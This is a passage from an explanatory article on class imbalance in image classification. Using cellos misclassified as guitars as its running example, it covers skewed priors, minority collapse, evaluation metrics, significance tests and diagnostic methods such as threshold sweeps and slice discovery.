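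A likely reason is that a few dozen images contain little variety, so a handful of features is enough to recognise all of them. If nearly all of the 100 cello photographs show a bow, the network can recognise them by the bow and learn little about endpins or f-holes. It then has few features for recognising a cello when the cellist has put the bow down. The measurements on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. In test images that the network got wrong, many of the features it relied on for rare classes had only about half their usual training values.

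*Normalizing Batch Normalization for Long-Tailed Recognition*, however, reports that features specific to rare classes are much weaker than those specific to common ones, and Shinde and colleagues likewise treat strong features as typical of common classes. These results may be compatible with the earlier finding, because a feature can respond strongly to the few training images it fits and weakly to new ones, and the studies measure strength in different ways. Without a common measurement to settle the matter, the claim that rare classes have fewer features is safer than the claim about how strong those features are.

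The features of a rare class can also lie in the wrong place. A class's centre is the average of the features of all its images. *Feature distribution learning based on variance transfer and center shift* (2026) reports that the observed centres of tail classes are often shifted from the true ones, and tend to be shifted towards the nearest head class. Chance alone would shift a centre in any direction, so a consistent direction suggests a systematic cause. For the cello, the nearest head class is presumably the guitar, so the network would place its boundary using an estimate of the average cello that is slightly too guitar-like.

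Training on more varied cello photographs is the most direct way to fix both problems. Training longer on the same 100 photographs doesn't add variety. Shifting the decision threshold can partly offset a displaced centre, but it can't supply features that the network never learned.

### Longer weight vectors and merged classes

Without the bias term, a logit equals the length of the class's weight vector times the length of the feature vector times the cosine of the angle between them. Zhu and colleagues describe an earlier finding that networks trained on unbalanced data have longer weight vectors for head classes, which raises the logits of those classes.

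A classifier with many instrument labels might have a guitar vector of length 1.3 and a cello vector of length 1. If a photograph's feature vector has length 5 and is at an angle of 50° to the cello vector and 55° to the guitar vector, it is closer in direction to the cello vector. But the cello logit is 5 × 1 × cos 50° ≈ 3.2 and the guitar logit is 5 × 1.3 × cos 55° ≈ 3.7, so the classifier labels the photograph "guitar".

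With only two labels, this effect largely disappears. The two probabilities always add up to 1, so every training step adds to the guitar vector exactly what it subtracts from the cello vector. If both vectors start small, they end up about equally long and pointing in opposite directions. The tilt towards "guitar" then lies in the biases and in the weights on features that both instruments share.

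Training longer, or on more data with the same ratio of guitar to cello images, wouldn't obviously even out the lengths of the two classes' weight vectors. A longer vector multiplies the logit, so the excess is larger for images with strong features. Shifting the threshold by a fixed amount therefore corrects the error only on average.

Researchers disagree about how much of the problem lies in the last layer. *Balanced Meta-Softmax* (2020) cites a view, from earlier work by Kang and colleagues, that only the last layer of the network underperforms. In its own experiments, training this layer separately wasn't enough on LVIS, an extremely imbalanced dataset.

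The unbalanced version of CIFAR-10 gives a rough estimate. The ResNet reached a balanced accuracy of 72.6% on it, compared with 92.7% when trained on the full, balanced set. Keeping the features from unbalanced training and retraining only the last layer on the full set brought balanced accuracy to between 78% and 80%. That recovers about a third of the loss. The rest lies in the features, so on this dataset the view that only the last layer underperforms looks wrong. (The full set has about four times as many images, so the gap reflects scarcity as well as imbalance.)

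At much higher ratios the last layer can fail completely. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) studies a simplified network in which the features of each training image can take any value, within a limit on their overall size, and the weights of the last layer have a similar limit. When all classes have the same number of images, the best solution spreads the weight vectors as far apart as possible, which for ten classes puts every pair about 96 degrees apart.

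When some classes are rare, the common ones make up most of the loss, so the best solution uses the limited weights mainly to separate the common classes. As the imbalance ratio grows, the angles between the rare classes' vectors shrink, and above a certain finite ratio the vectors merge into one. The network then gives all the rare classes the same probability, whatever the image shows. Fang and colleagues call this merging minority collapse. They found the finite threshold by solving the model numerically, but proved that collapse occurs only in the limit where the ratio grows without bound.

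They then found the same collapse in real networks. An 18-layer ResNet trained on seven common and three rare classes collapsed at a ratio of 3,000 on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and at 5,000 on CIFAR-10. Collapse occurred at lower ratios with stronger weight decay, a common setting that keeps weights small. A ratio of ten to one is far below these, and if cello is the only rare class, its vector has no other rare class's vector to merge with. A classifier trained on thousands of guitars but only a few photographs each of cellos, violas and double basses would be more at risk. Even before a full collapse, the vectors of those three classes would lie closer together than they should.

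Another of their experiments varied only the number of images in the common classes. Each rare class always had 6 training images on FashionMNIST, or 5 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the rare classes was worse when the common classes had 1,000 times as many images than when all classes had the same few, so the extra common images caused the drop. The prior explains some of this, since the networks gave many rare images a common label. Repeating the rare images during training helped, but on FashionMNIST accuracy on the rare classes was still between 8% and 57%, depending on the network and the number of rare classes.

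Ten times as many images of every class wouldn't prevent minority collapse in the simplified model, because its loss uses each class's share of the data, not the number of images. Longer training wouldn't help either, since the model already describes networks at the end of training. Adjusting the logits can't undo the collapse. Raising them by the same amount for all the rare classes would move images out of "guitar", but cello, viola and double bass would still be tied on every photograph. Raising only the cello logit would cause images of all three to be labelled "cello".

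## Measuring the error, before and after a correction

The ten-to-one prior and the shortage of cello photographs both lead the classifier to label cellos "guitar". Measuring how often this happens mostly requires counting the errors on a suitable set of photographs.

### Choosing the test photographs

Developers first remove duplicate images, because a folder of 100 cello files may contain only 60 different pictures, and then count the training labels. They can calculate the imbalance ratio and the priors from this count, but to find out how many cellos the classifier gets wrong, they have to test it on photographs that weren't used in training.

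Setting aside a random fifth of the 1,100 photographs would leave 200 guitars and only 20 cellos for testing, which is too few. Even with 30 test cellos, a classifier that labels 24 of them correctly has a measured recall of 80%, but another 30 cellos could easily give 70% or 90%. A confidence interval shows how wide this uncertainty is. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, list the Wilson interval among the established methods for proportions. For a recall r measured on n photographs, it runs between the two values of

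[r + z²/(2n) ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 24 correct out of 30, the interval is 63% to 90%. With 240 out of 300, it is 75% to 84%. Ten times as many cellos make the interval only about three times narrower, because its width shrinks roughly with the square root of n.

The formula assumes that the photographs are independent. If all 300 cello pictures come from ten concerts, and the classifier tends to get a whole concert right or wrong, the test has closer to ten independent observations than 300. Baygin and colleagues show how uncertain a result from so few observations is: an accuracy of 70% on 10 participants has a 95% interval from 35% to 93%. Pictures from one concert should also all go in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the network can do well on the test by recognising the stage.

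The best solution is to collect more photographs of cellos for the test, perhaps 300, alongside 300 or more of guitars. The test set doesn't need the same mix as the training set, because each class's recall depends only on photographs of that class. If no more cello photographs are available, developers can use cross-validation. They split the 1,100 photographs into five parts and train five networks, each on four parts, then test each network on the part left out of its training. This tests all 100 cellos, although each network is trained on only 80.

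### Reading the confusion matrix

A confusion matrix is a table with a row for each true class and a column for each label that the classifier can give. For the classifier with recalls of 60% for cello and 98% for guitar, it looks like this:

| True class | Labelled "cello" | Labelled "guitar" |
|---|---|---|
| Cello | 60 | 40 |
| Guitar | 20 | 980 |

The rows give the recalls. The columns give the precision of each label, which is the share of images given that label for which it is correct. The classifier labelled 80 photographs "cello" and 60 of them were cellos, so the precision of "cello" is 75%. For "guitar" it is 980 out of 1,020, or 96%.

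The next step is to compare the two directions of confusion, each as a share of its row. The classifier labels 40% of the cellos "guitar" and 2% of the guitars "cello". The raw counts, 40 and 20, make the error look much less one-sided than it is, because there are ten times as many guitars as cellos.

Precision, unlike recall, changes with the mix of classes. If π is the share of cellos in a collection, r the recall for cello and f the share of guitars labelled "cello", then

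precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

When r is 60% and f is 2%, the precision of "cello" is 75% if guitars are ten times as common as cellos and 97% if the two are equally common. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, precision falls from 0.889 to 0.008 as the positive class (the class of interest, here cello) shrinks from half of the data to one in a thousand, with both recalls unchanged. Precision measured on a test set with extra cellos therefore needs recalculating for the collection where people will use the classifier.

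That recalculation also needs a test set with many guitars. If the test set has 300, a false-alarm rate of 2% means that only six guitars were called cellos, and the rate's 95% interval is about 0.9% to 4.3%. At ten guitars per cello, the precision of "cello" could be from 58% to 87%, even if the recall of 60% were exactly right.

### Trucks and automobiles

Birchfield's experiment, with 90 trucks and 400 images of each other class in training, shows the same steps on four classes. Its overall accuracy of 50.3% comes from this matrix, with 150 test images in each row:

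| True class | "Cat" | "Dog" | "Automobile" | "Truck" | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 60 | 68 | 20 | 2 | 40% |
| Dog | 47 | 95 | 7 | 1 | 63% |
| Automobile | 9 | 5 | 134 | 2 | 89% |
| Truck | 21 | 13 | 103 | 13 | 9% |
| Precision | 44% | 52% | 51% | 72% | |
| Share of all labels given | 23% | 30% | 44% | 3% | |

The network labelled 103 trucks as automobiles and only 2 automobiles as trucks. Cats and dogs also look alike, but they had equal numbers of training images, and the network confused them in both directions, labelling 68 cats as dogs and 47 dogs as cats. That gap is a little too large to attribute to the choice of test images. A trained network can lean moderately towards one of two equally common classes, but the errors between trucks and automobiles were far more one-sided.

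Cellos and guitars should show the same pattern, in which a scarce class resembles a common one and nearly all the errors between them favour the common one. The label "truck" also has the highest precision of the four, because the network used it only 18 times and was right 13 times. A shifted cut-off produces high precision with low recall, since only images with strong evidence for the class get past it. "Automobile" has the reverse, 89% recall and 51% precision, because the network gives that label to the trucks it misses.

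Birchfield calls the truck result the standard sign of class imbalance and attributes the cat-dog errors to visual similarity. The matrix is consistent with this explanation, though one-sided confusion can have other causes. The precision of "truck" is less certain than its recall. The 95% interval for recall (13 of 150) is 5% to 14%, which is low throughout, but the interval for precision (13 of 18) is 49% to 88%. On a collection with the same mix as the training set, trucks would be rarer and the precision of "truck" would fall to about 37%.

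### Predictions more skewed than the data

Trucks make up 25% of the test set, but the network labels only 3% of the images "truck". Part of this gap arises because trucks were only 7% of the training images. But even on a collection with 7% trucks, the error rates in the matrix imply that the network would label only about 1.6% of the images "truck". Its predictions are more skewed than its training data, an effect researchers call bias amplification.

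Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) made the idea widely known with *Men Also Like Shopping*, a study of gender in photographs. They used 212 human activities from imSitu, a collection of images labelled with an activity and the person or thing doing it. For each activity, they calculated the share of men among the men and women doing it, first in the training labels and then in a model's predictions for new images. Men were 33% of the people cooking in the training set but 16% in the predictions. For serving, the share of men fell from 40% to 12%.

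The average amplification across activities was smaller, with the share of the more common gender rising by 0.050, or five percentage points. The rise was 0.072 for activities where that gender already had at least 70% of the training images. A second test used MS-COCO, a set of images of everyday scenes, with 66 kinds of object in place of activities. The mean rise there was 0.036, and 0.081 for the most skewed objects. Only 46% of the activities and 66% of the objects showed amplification. Zhao and colleagues also compared predictions with the training labels, assuming that the new images had the same mix.

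In those tests the imbalance lies within a label, between men and women who cook. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) use a definition closer to the cello problem. They subtract the share of images that belong to a class from the share that a classifier assigns to it. They derive this difference for two overlapping normal curves and the best possible cut-off, and find that it depends only on the prior and the distance between the curves. At a distance of 2, with ten guitars for every cello, the best classifier labels 94.6% of the photographs "guitar", though only 90.9% are guitars. At a distance of 1, it labels 99.4% of them "guitar".

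Leino and colleagues say this excess cannot be avoided without losing accuracy. In the formula, it is zero when the classes are equal in size, but it can still appear in practice. In simulations with balanced classes, gradient descent gave too much weight to weakly informative features when training data were scarce. If more of those features pointed to one class than to the other, the classifier predicted that class too often. The effect shrank as the training set grew.

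In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) investigated when amplification occurs by creating the bias themselves. They divided the classes of an image collection into two halves, labelled positive and negative, and inverted the light and dark tones of some images. In one version they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones, so inversion was a useful but unreliable clue to the label. A concert stage in the background could be a similar clue for the cello classifier.

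The networks amplified the bias most strongly early in training, when they relied on inversion because it was easier to recognise than the objects. Amplification then declined as they learned the objects, and rose slightly near the end. When Hall and colleagues had the networks predict inversion instead, with the object as the misleading clue, the networks weakened the bias early in training. Amplification was also lower with very small and very large training sets than with those in between. These results cover two labels and two artificial groups, so they show what can happen but not how large the effect is in ordinary collections.

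The measured error therefore depends on when in training it is measured. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) cut one class of CIFAR-10 from 5,000 images to 500, the same ten-to-one ratio as guitars to cellos, and trained an 18-layer ResNet. The network needed 164% more passes through the data to reach 90% training accuracy on the small class than to reach 90% overall. With 50 images in the small class it needed 292% more, and with 4,000 it needed no extra passes. Larger networks needed less extra training. A developer who watched only overall accuracy could have stopped well before the network learned the rare class.

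Papers define bias amplification differently, so their reported values may not be comparable. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024), for instance, uses the term for a widening gap in error rates between two groups. It divides the gap under one model trained on both groups by the gap under two models, each trained on one group alone, and counts any ratio above 1 as amplification. That ratio can exceed 1 even when the groups are the same size, and it doesn't necessarily rise when a classifier overuses a label.

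### What summary numbers leave out

Suppose developers lower the threshold for "cello", so that the classifier finds 75 of the 100 test cellos instead of 60 but also labels 50 of the 1,000 guitars "cello" instead of 20. Common summaries disagree about whether this is an improvement:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recall for cello | 60% | 75% |
| Recall for guitar | 98% | 95% |
| Precision of "cello" | 75% | 60% |
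| Accuracy | 94.5% | 93.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 79% | 85% |
| F1 for cello | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Area under the ROC curve | unchanged | unchanged |

Accuracy falls because it is the average of the two recalls weighted by class size, so a three-point loss in guitar recall outweighs a fifteen-point gain in cello recall. Accuracy alone can't be used to distinguish a classifier that recognises cellos from one that labels every image "guitar".

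Balanced accuracy rises, but it doesn't show the number of false alarms. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* warns that balanced accuracy can overstate how useful a medical detector is, because even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when most patients are healthy. Similarly, in a photo library with 100,000 guitars and 100 cellos, the original classifier, with a balanced accuracy of 79%, would label about 2,000 guitars and 60 cellos as "cello".

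F1, the usual form of the F-score, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals

F1 = 2 × correct cellos / (2 × correct cellos + false cellos + missed cellos)

In this example, the correction lowers precision from 75% to 60% and raises recall from 60% to 75%. F1 stays at 0.67, although most errors were cellos called guitars before the correction and most are guitars called cellos after it. F1 for cello also doesn't count the guitars that the classifier gets right, and the score depends on which class developers choose. The original classifier's F1 for guitar is 0.97. F1 also changes with the class mix, because precision does, so scores from test sets with different mixes aren't comparable.

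An ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows how a classifier performs across all thresholds, so developers don't have to choose one. They move the threshold for "cello" from high to low and plot cello recall against the share of guitars labelled "cello". The area under the curve, or AUC, is the measure of ranking that hardly differed between the two chest-scan models. Correcting a classifier by lowering its threshold moves it along the same curve, so the AUC doesn't change. A classifier could even have a perfect AUC and label no cellos correctly, if every cello scored above every guitar but below the threshold.

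ROC curves also don't show precision, because each axis is a rate within one true class. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over the same range of thresholds, and average precision summarises it in one number. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) compares the two curves on a balanced group and on one with 5% positive cases. The ROC curves were identical, with an area of 0.934, while average precision fell from 0.918 to 0.463. Random scores would give about 0.05 on the second group, so 0.463 is still far better than chance. A reader therefore needs to know the class mix to judge whether an average precision is good.

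In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that the precision-recall area is not generally the better measure when classes are unbalanced, although it is commonly recommended. They show that both areas depend on how many guitars score above each cello. The ROC area weights all these ranking errors equally, while the precision-recall area gives more weight to those near the top of the ranking.

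If a classifier ranks eight photographs from most to least cello-like and the two cellos come second and sixth, the ROC area is 0.58 and the average precision is 0.42. Moving either the upper cello to first place or the lower one to fifth would raise the ROC area to 0.67. Average precision would rise to 0.67 if the upper cello moved, but only to 0.45 if the lower one did. Doubtful cellos tend to rank low, so a correction that mainly helps them can look almost worthless when judged by average precision.

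The extra weight that precision-recall area puts on the top of the ranking can also favour one source of images over another. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, with 5% and 1% positive cases, and repeatedly chose the change that most improved precision-recall area. The group with 5% gained more, and in the more realistic version of the simulation the ranking within the other group got worse. Choosing changes by ROC area improved the ranking in both groups. On four real datasets, all tables rather than images, they found the same pattern where the groups differed greatly in their share of positive cases, and mixed results elsewhere. If cellos are common in images from orchestras but rare in images from folk clubs, tuning by precision-recall area could improve results for the orchestras at the expense of the clubs. Users of a search tool that shows only its top results may still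 want that extra weight.

For two instruments, reporting the whole confusion matrix is safer, because readers can calculate accuracy, balanced accuracy, precision and F1 from its four numbers. The areas under the curves also help to check whether a correction improved the ranking or only moved the threshold.

### Comparing two versions on the same photographs

Suppose developers retrain the network, and recall on 300 test cellos rises from 80% (240 correct) to 85% (255 correct). The 95% intervals, 75% to 84% and 81% to 89%, overlap. Comparing them is a poor way to judge whether the gain is due to chance, because it ignores the fact that both versions labelled the same photographs.

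McNemar's test, which Baygin and colleagues list for such paired comparisons, uses only the photographs that exactly one version classifies correctly. Suppose the new network corrects 23 of the old one's mistakes and makes 8 new ones. If the two versions were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the right one on any of these 31 photographs, and a split at least as uneven as 23 to 8, in either direction, would occur about 1% of the time. The gain is therefore probably real.

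The same five-point gain could also come from 55 corrected mistakes and 40 new ones. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 15% of the time, so the evidence would be much weaker. Developers therefore need to keep the label that each version gives to each photograph, because these counts can't be calculated from the two recalls alone.

The guitars need a separate test. Pooling all the photographs would measure overall accuracy, and a loss on the more numerous guitars could cancel a gain on the cellos. If the only change is a lower threshold for "cello", labels can change only from "guitar" to "cello", so cello recall can't fall and guitar recall can't rise. There is then little reason to test the direction of either change, but the sizes are still uncertain. Whether finding 15 more cellos is worth mislabelling 30 more guitars depends on what people use the labels for.

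Developers should choose the threshold, and the version to keep, on separate validation photographs. If they try twenty settings and report the one with the best test recall, part of its lead will be luck. McNemar's test compares only the two networks they trained. Another run with the same method but different random starting weights could label some cellos differently, so developers need several runs of each version to show that the method itself helps.

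## Establishing whether imbalance is the cause

A classifier that labels 40% of cellos "guitar" but only 2% of guitars "cello" makes the one-sided errors expected from imbalance, but other faults can produce the same error rates. If all the guitar photographs show a concert stage and most of the cello photographs show a living room, the network may learn to label any photograph of a stage "guitar". It would then mislabel cellos on stage even if the two classes were the same size. Lowering the threshold for "cello" or adding more cellos in living rooms would do little to correct this, so it is worth finding the cause before choosing a correction.

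There are six main candidates:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed prior | Try every threshold on new photographs | Some threshold gives high recall for both instruments |
| Too few cellos | Retrain with 1,000 cellos instead of 100 | The network ranks new photographs much better |
| Visual similarity | Train on many photographs of both, in equal numbers | Errors remain and go in both directions |
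| Wrong labels | Have people relabel photographs without seeing the old labels | Many "missed cellos" are guitars, or many training "guitars" are cellos |
| Several instruments in one picture | Crop the picture to the cello | The label changes to "cello" |
| Background or posture | Change the background or turn the instrument | The label changes although the instrument hasn't |

Several of these can act at once, so the tests often measure how much each cause contributes instead of picking out a single one.

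### Trying every threshold

The test that requires the least work is a threshold sweep, which needs no retraining. Developers record the network's cello probability for each validation photograph and calculate recall for cellos and for guitars at every possible threshold.

The model with two overlapping curves shows what to expect. Here are four thresholds for two networks trained on ten guitars per cello, one whose features separate the instruments fairly well (d = 2) and one whose features separate them poorly (d = 1):

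| Threshold for "cello" | Cello recall, d = 2 | Guitar recall, d = 2 | Cello recall, d = 1 | Guitar recall, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% | 98% | 4% | 99.7% |
| 20% | 71% | 93% | 34% | 92% |
| 9.1% | 84% | 84% | 69% | 69% |
| 5% | 91% | 75% | 87% | 44% |

When d = 2, the network misses 56 of every 100 cellos. Lowering the threshold to 9.1% recovers 40 of them, and guitar recall is still 84%, so the prior caused most of the misses. When d = 1, no threshold works well, because high cello recall requires calling many guitars cellos. In that case, the problem is the features. Cello recall alone would not show this, because a threshold of zero finds every cello.

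The best threshold also helps show whether imbalance is the cause. If the network's probabilities are accurate, balanced accuracy peaks when the threshold equals the cello prior, 1/11 or 9.1%, where the evidence for the two instruments is equally strong. A peak at 1% would suggest that something besides the prior pushes the scores towards "guitar". But a small validation set can't locate the peak exactly, because it is rather flat. With d = 2, balanced accuracy changes by less than three points between thresholds of 5% and 20%.

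When no threshold works, the sweep doesn't show why. The features could be poor because the network was trained on only 100 cello images, because the instruments look alike, or because many labels are wrong.

### Three training sets

Retraining can separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of having few cellos. Developers train the same network on 1,000 guitars and 100 cellos, on 100 of each, and on 1,000 of each, and test all three on the same new photographs with the threshold at 50%. These invented results show how to read the comparison:

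| Guitars / cellos in training | Cello recall | Guitar recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 / 100 | 44% | 98% | 92% |
| 100 / 100 | 77% | 77% | 86% |
| 1,000 / 1,000 | 93% | 93% | 98% |

Removing 900 guitars from the training data raises cello recall by 33 points. Only the change in the ratio of guitars to cellos can explain that gain, because the network has no more cellos to learn from and ranks the photographs worse, with AUC falling from 92% to 86%. AUC falls because the discarded guitars had helped the network learn useful features.

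Adding 900 cellos to the original set raises the AUC from 92% to 98%, so the scarcity of cellos also hurt performance. Sweeping the decision threshold helps separate the effect of scarcity from that of the prior. If the original network reaches 84% recall on both instruments at its best threshold, the prior accounts for 40 of the 49 points between 44% and 93% recall, and scarcity for the other 9. The remaining 7 points are lost to something else, perhaps photographs in which the two instruments look the same.

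If the ratio of guitars to cellos had no effect, the network trained on 100 images of each would still call cellos guitars much more often than the reverse. The AUC would be about the same with 100 cello images as with 1,000 if having few of them did no harm.

Each network should get the same number of weight updates, because one pass through 200 photographs involves far fewer updates than one pass through 2,000. The result may also depend on which 100 guitars remain, so developers should repeat that run with several random selections. Developers often don't have 900 more cellos, in which case they can train on 25, 50 and 100 of each instrument instead. If the AUC is still rising steeply at 100, more cellos would probably help.

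### Zebras and guineafowl

Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues (2026) made part of this comparison with real data in *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*. They trained 50-layer ResNets to recognise 17 kinds of animal in pictures from automatic cameras in Kenya. The balanced training sets had 700 images of each animal, while the unbalanced ones had every available image. The largest unbalanced set had 44,622 images of impalas but only 2% as many of warthogs, its rarest animal.

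Warthogs made up 2% of the 44,622 images in the unbalanced set, or about 900 images, compared with 700 in the balanced set. The networks trained on the unbalanced set still recognised warthogs less often, despite having more examples to learn from. Recall also fell for five other animals, including buffalo and vervet monkeys, while it rose for impalas and other common species. The changes were generally between 5 and 10 percentage points. Scarcity can't explain why recall fell when there were more images, so the ratio between species is the likely cause.

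Imbalance also determined which way the networks confused similar-looking animals. Plains zebras look like the rarer Grévy's zebras, and vulturine guineafowl look like the rarer helmeted guineafowl, so both pairs are easy to confuse. Networks trained on balanced data mistook each animal for its look-alike at similar rates. Networks trained on unbalanced data tended to label the rarer animal as the more common one, but not the reverse. This is the closest published parallel to classifiers calling a cello a guitar.

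Hockerts and colleagues stopped training once a network labelled 97% of all its training images correctly, so some of the loss may come from stopping before the network had learned the rare animals, rather than from the prior. A threshold sweep would help separate these two effects of the ratio.

The training labels also came from volunteers, who themselves tended to mistake the rarer animal for the more common one. Some pictures labelled "plains zebra" probably showed Grévy's zebras, and including every picture with that label would have added more of these errors.

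### Confusion without much imbalance

Classifiers confuse instruments even when their classes are about the same size. The standard ImageNet training set has between 732 and 1,300 images per class, so the largest class is less than twice the size of the smallest. In *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, Vermeire and Martens (2020) ran MobileNet V2, a small Google network trained on ImageNet, on 2,015 photographs of acoustic guitars. It labelled 111 of them "electric guitar", 41 "banjo", 21 "violin" and 15 "cello".

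The order roughly follows how much each instrument looks like an acoustic guitar, as expected if similarity were the main cause. The rates are low, at 5.5% for electric guitars and 0.7% for cellos. Some of the photographs were probably in the training set, which would make the network seem more accurate than it is on new ones. The published counts also cover only guitars mistaken for other instruments, so they can't show whether cellos are mistaken for guitars more often than guitars are for cellos.

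### Wrong labels and crowded pictures

ImageNet's labels are another source of apparent errors. Giunchiglia, Bagchi and Diao (2022), in *Visual Ground Truth Construction as Faceted Classification*, examined 3,660 ImageNet pictures in nine categories of musical instrument, which didn't include cellos. They judged 263 of the 505 pictures labelled "acoustic guitar" to be good examples. Another 188 showed several kinds of object, and 54 (11%) had the wrong label, including a picture of a guitar-shaped birthday cake.

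Giunchiglia and colleagues applied a strict standard, counting a guitar-shaped body without strings or frets as mislabelled, and found wrong labels on about 7% of all the pictures. An earlier audit of about 10,000 ImageNet pictures found wrong labels on fewer than 3%. Either rate could matter a great deal for a rare class.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs labeled "guitar" and 100 labeled "cello", and 2% of each group show the other instrument. Then 20 of the 118 cellos, about one in six, are labeled "guitar", while only 2 of the 982 guitars are labeled "cello". The same error rate in both groups therefore trains the network to call cellos guitars much more than the reverse.

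To check for wrong labels, people can relabel all the test cellos the network missed and a random sample of those it classified correctly, without seeing the old labels or the network's answers. Checking only the mistakes would find only the wrong labels that lower the network's measured accuracy. The training folder for guitars also needs checking, because mislabelled cellos there do the most damage.

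Pictures with several instruments are a different problem, since the label may be right but incomplete. If a photograph of a cellist beside a guitarist is labeled "cello", a network that outputs "guitar" has correctly identified an instrument in the picture. A simple way to test whether the guitar caused that output is to crop the picture to the cello and classify it again.

In *Learning visual explanations for DCNN-based image classifiers using an attention mechanism*, Gkartzonika, Gkalelis and Mezaris (2022) used heat maps of the regions that contributed most to a class's score. For each mislabelled picture, they compared the map for the correct label with the map for the network's answer. The maps usually highlighted different places when the picture contained two objects, but they highlighted the same place when the classes merely looked alike.

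Matching maps are weaker evidence than differing ones. Vermeire and Martens used another kind of heat map on a photograph of a chihuahua and found that the maps for "chihuahua", "French bulldog" and "tennis ball" were almost indistinguishable, even though a chihuahua does not look like a tennis ball.

In a more direct test, a program divides the picture into segments and covers them one after another, for instance with the picture's average colour, until the network gives the correct label. This succeeded within 15 seconds for 86% of 2,121 mislabelled photographs, including 13 of the 15 guitars labelled "cello". It failed for 63 of the 122 computer mice that the network had labelled "desk" or "desktop computer", and all 63 pictures contained both a mouse and the object the network had named.

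The covered segments can also suggest a cause. In photographs of tigers labelled "tiger cat", the covered segments were parts of the animal, which suggests that visual similarity caused the error. In a photograph of a beacon labelled "missile", they were clouds that resembled an exhaust plume.

### Posture and background

A network can learn to tell cellos from guitars partly by the angle of the instrument. There is some evidence of this with cellos and violins. Feichtenhofer, Pinz and colleagues (2018), in *What have we learned from deep representations for action recognition?*, studied a network trained on UCF101, a set of short videos of 101 activities. It labelled 15% of the cello-playing videos as violin playing. UCF101 has 25 groups of four to seven clips for each activity, so imbalance is an unlikely explanation.

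Feichtenhofer and colleagues generated artificial inputs that produced the highest possible score for each activity. The inputs for cello and violin differed mainly in the instrument's alignment, which they suggest could explain the confusion. In *Self-supervised object detection from audio-visual correspondence*, Afouras, Asano and colleagues (2021) saw the same confusion in a system that learned to find instruments from videos without human labels. It sometimes took a vertical violin for a cello and a horizontal cello for a violin. They don't say how often this happened, but errors in both directions fit a reliance on angle better than a shortage of one instrument in the training data.

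To test whether the classifier relies on the instrument's angle, developers could cut an upright cello out of its photograph, turn it on its side and paste it back. If the cello probability falls sharply, the network was relying on the angle. They could also check whether the network labels an upright guitar a cello. Turning the whole photograph is easier but less conclusive, because the floor and the player turn too. If angle is the problem, adding photographs of cellos on their sides and guitars on stands might fix it, but adding another 900 upright cellos won't.

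Backgrounds can mislead a network even more. In Nautilus' *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018), the optics researcher Janelle Shane reports that Microsoft Azure's image-recognition service tagged photographs of empty green hillsides "sheep". It labelled sheep indoors as cats and sheep in people's arms as dogs. According to Shane, the network learned the field along with the animal because many training pictures showed sheep in fields.

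As with the leopard-print sofa, the main problem is misleading evidence rather than the prior. A higher threshold for "sheep" would remove some false tags but would also miss real sheep, and adding more pictures of sheep in fields would strengthen the association between the two. Pictures of empty fields and of sheep indoors would be more useful. Shane also mentions that the service was notorious for reporting giraffes everywhere, which was rumoured to be because its training data had too many of them. If the rumour is true, the giraffe errors are more like the guitar errors than the sheep errors are.

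### Searching for groups of errors

All these tests check a cause that someone already suspects. Slice discovery is a way to look for unsuspected causes. It searches for groups of similar images, called slices, on which a classifier does badly. One slice might be cellos without a bow.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-step method. First, a separate model, trained on images and text together, turns every picture into a list of numbers, so that pictures with similar content get similar lists. A clustering procedure then groups pictures that are alike in content, true label and the classifier's answer. Finally, the program finds the phrase whose list of numbers best matches each group. For a bird detector that gave false alarms on empty skies, the ideal result would be a group of such pictures with a description mentioning sky.

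To measure how well this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases with known weak slices, using photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings. The weaknesses came from rare subtypes, misleading correlations and wrong labels, which are all possible causes of the cello error. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Because it missed nearly two thirds of them, finding nothing is poor evidence that a classifier has no hidden weakness.

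Later work found the results hard to interpret. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), a user study, people shown the same slice formed different hypotheses about it. The study also found that a description can fit most of the pictures in a slice even though the classifier doesn't fail on all pictures that fit the description. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) reports that it is hard to tell from Domino's sample pictures which feature defines a slice. According to *GH-ESD* (2025), existing benchmarks mostly use simplified misleading correlations, so success on them may not carry over to messier collections.

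The most common mistake is to blame an attribute just because most of the misclassified images share it. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) treats an attribute as the cause only if, among images of the same class, the error rate is much higher with it than without it. Suppose 38 of the 40 missed cellos are made of brown wood, but so are 57 of the 60 correctly labelled ones. The error rate is then 40% for both brown cellos and the others, which gives no reason to blame the colour. If 28 of the 40 missed cellos have no bow, but only 2 of the correctly labelled ones lack it, the error rates are 93% without a bow and 17% with one. Developers should then repeat the comparison on new photographs, because a search through many attributes will turn up some differences by chance.

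Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object in *CB-SLICE* that descriptions from a separate language model may have little to do with how the classifier reached its answer. They work with classifiers that first predict named features, such as "bow" or "endpin", and then derive the label from those predictions. Their method groups errors by the features the classifier got wrong, and identifies the important features by changing each prediction and observing the effect. It recovered known faults better than earlier methods on several benchmarks, but it works only with classifiers of this kind.

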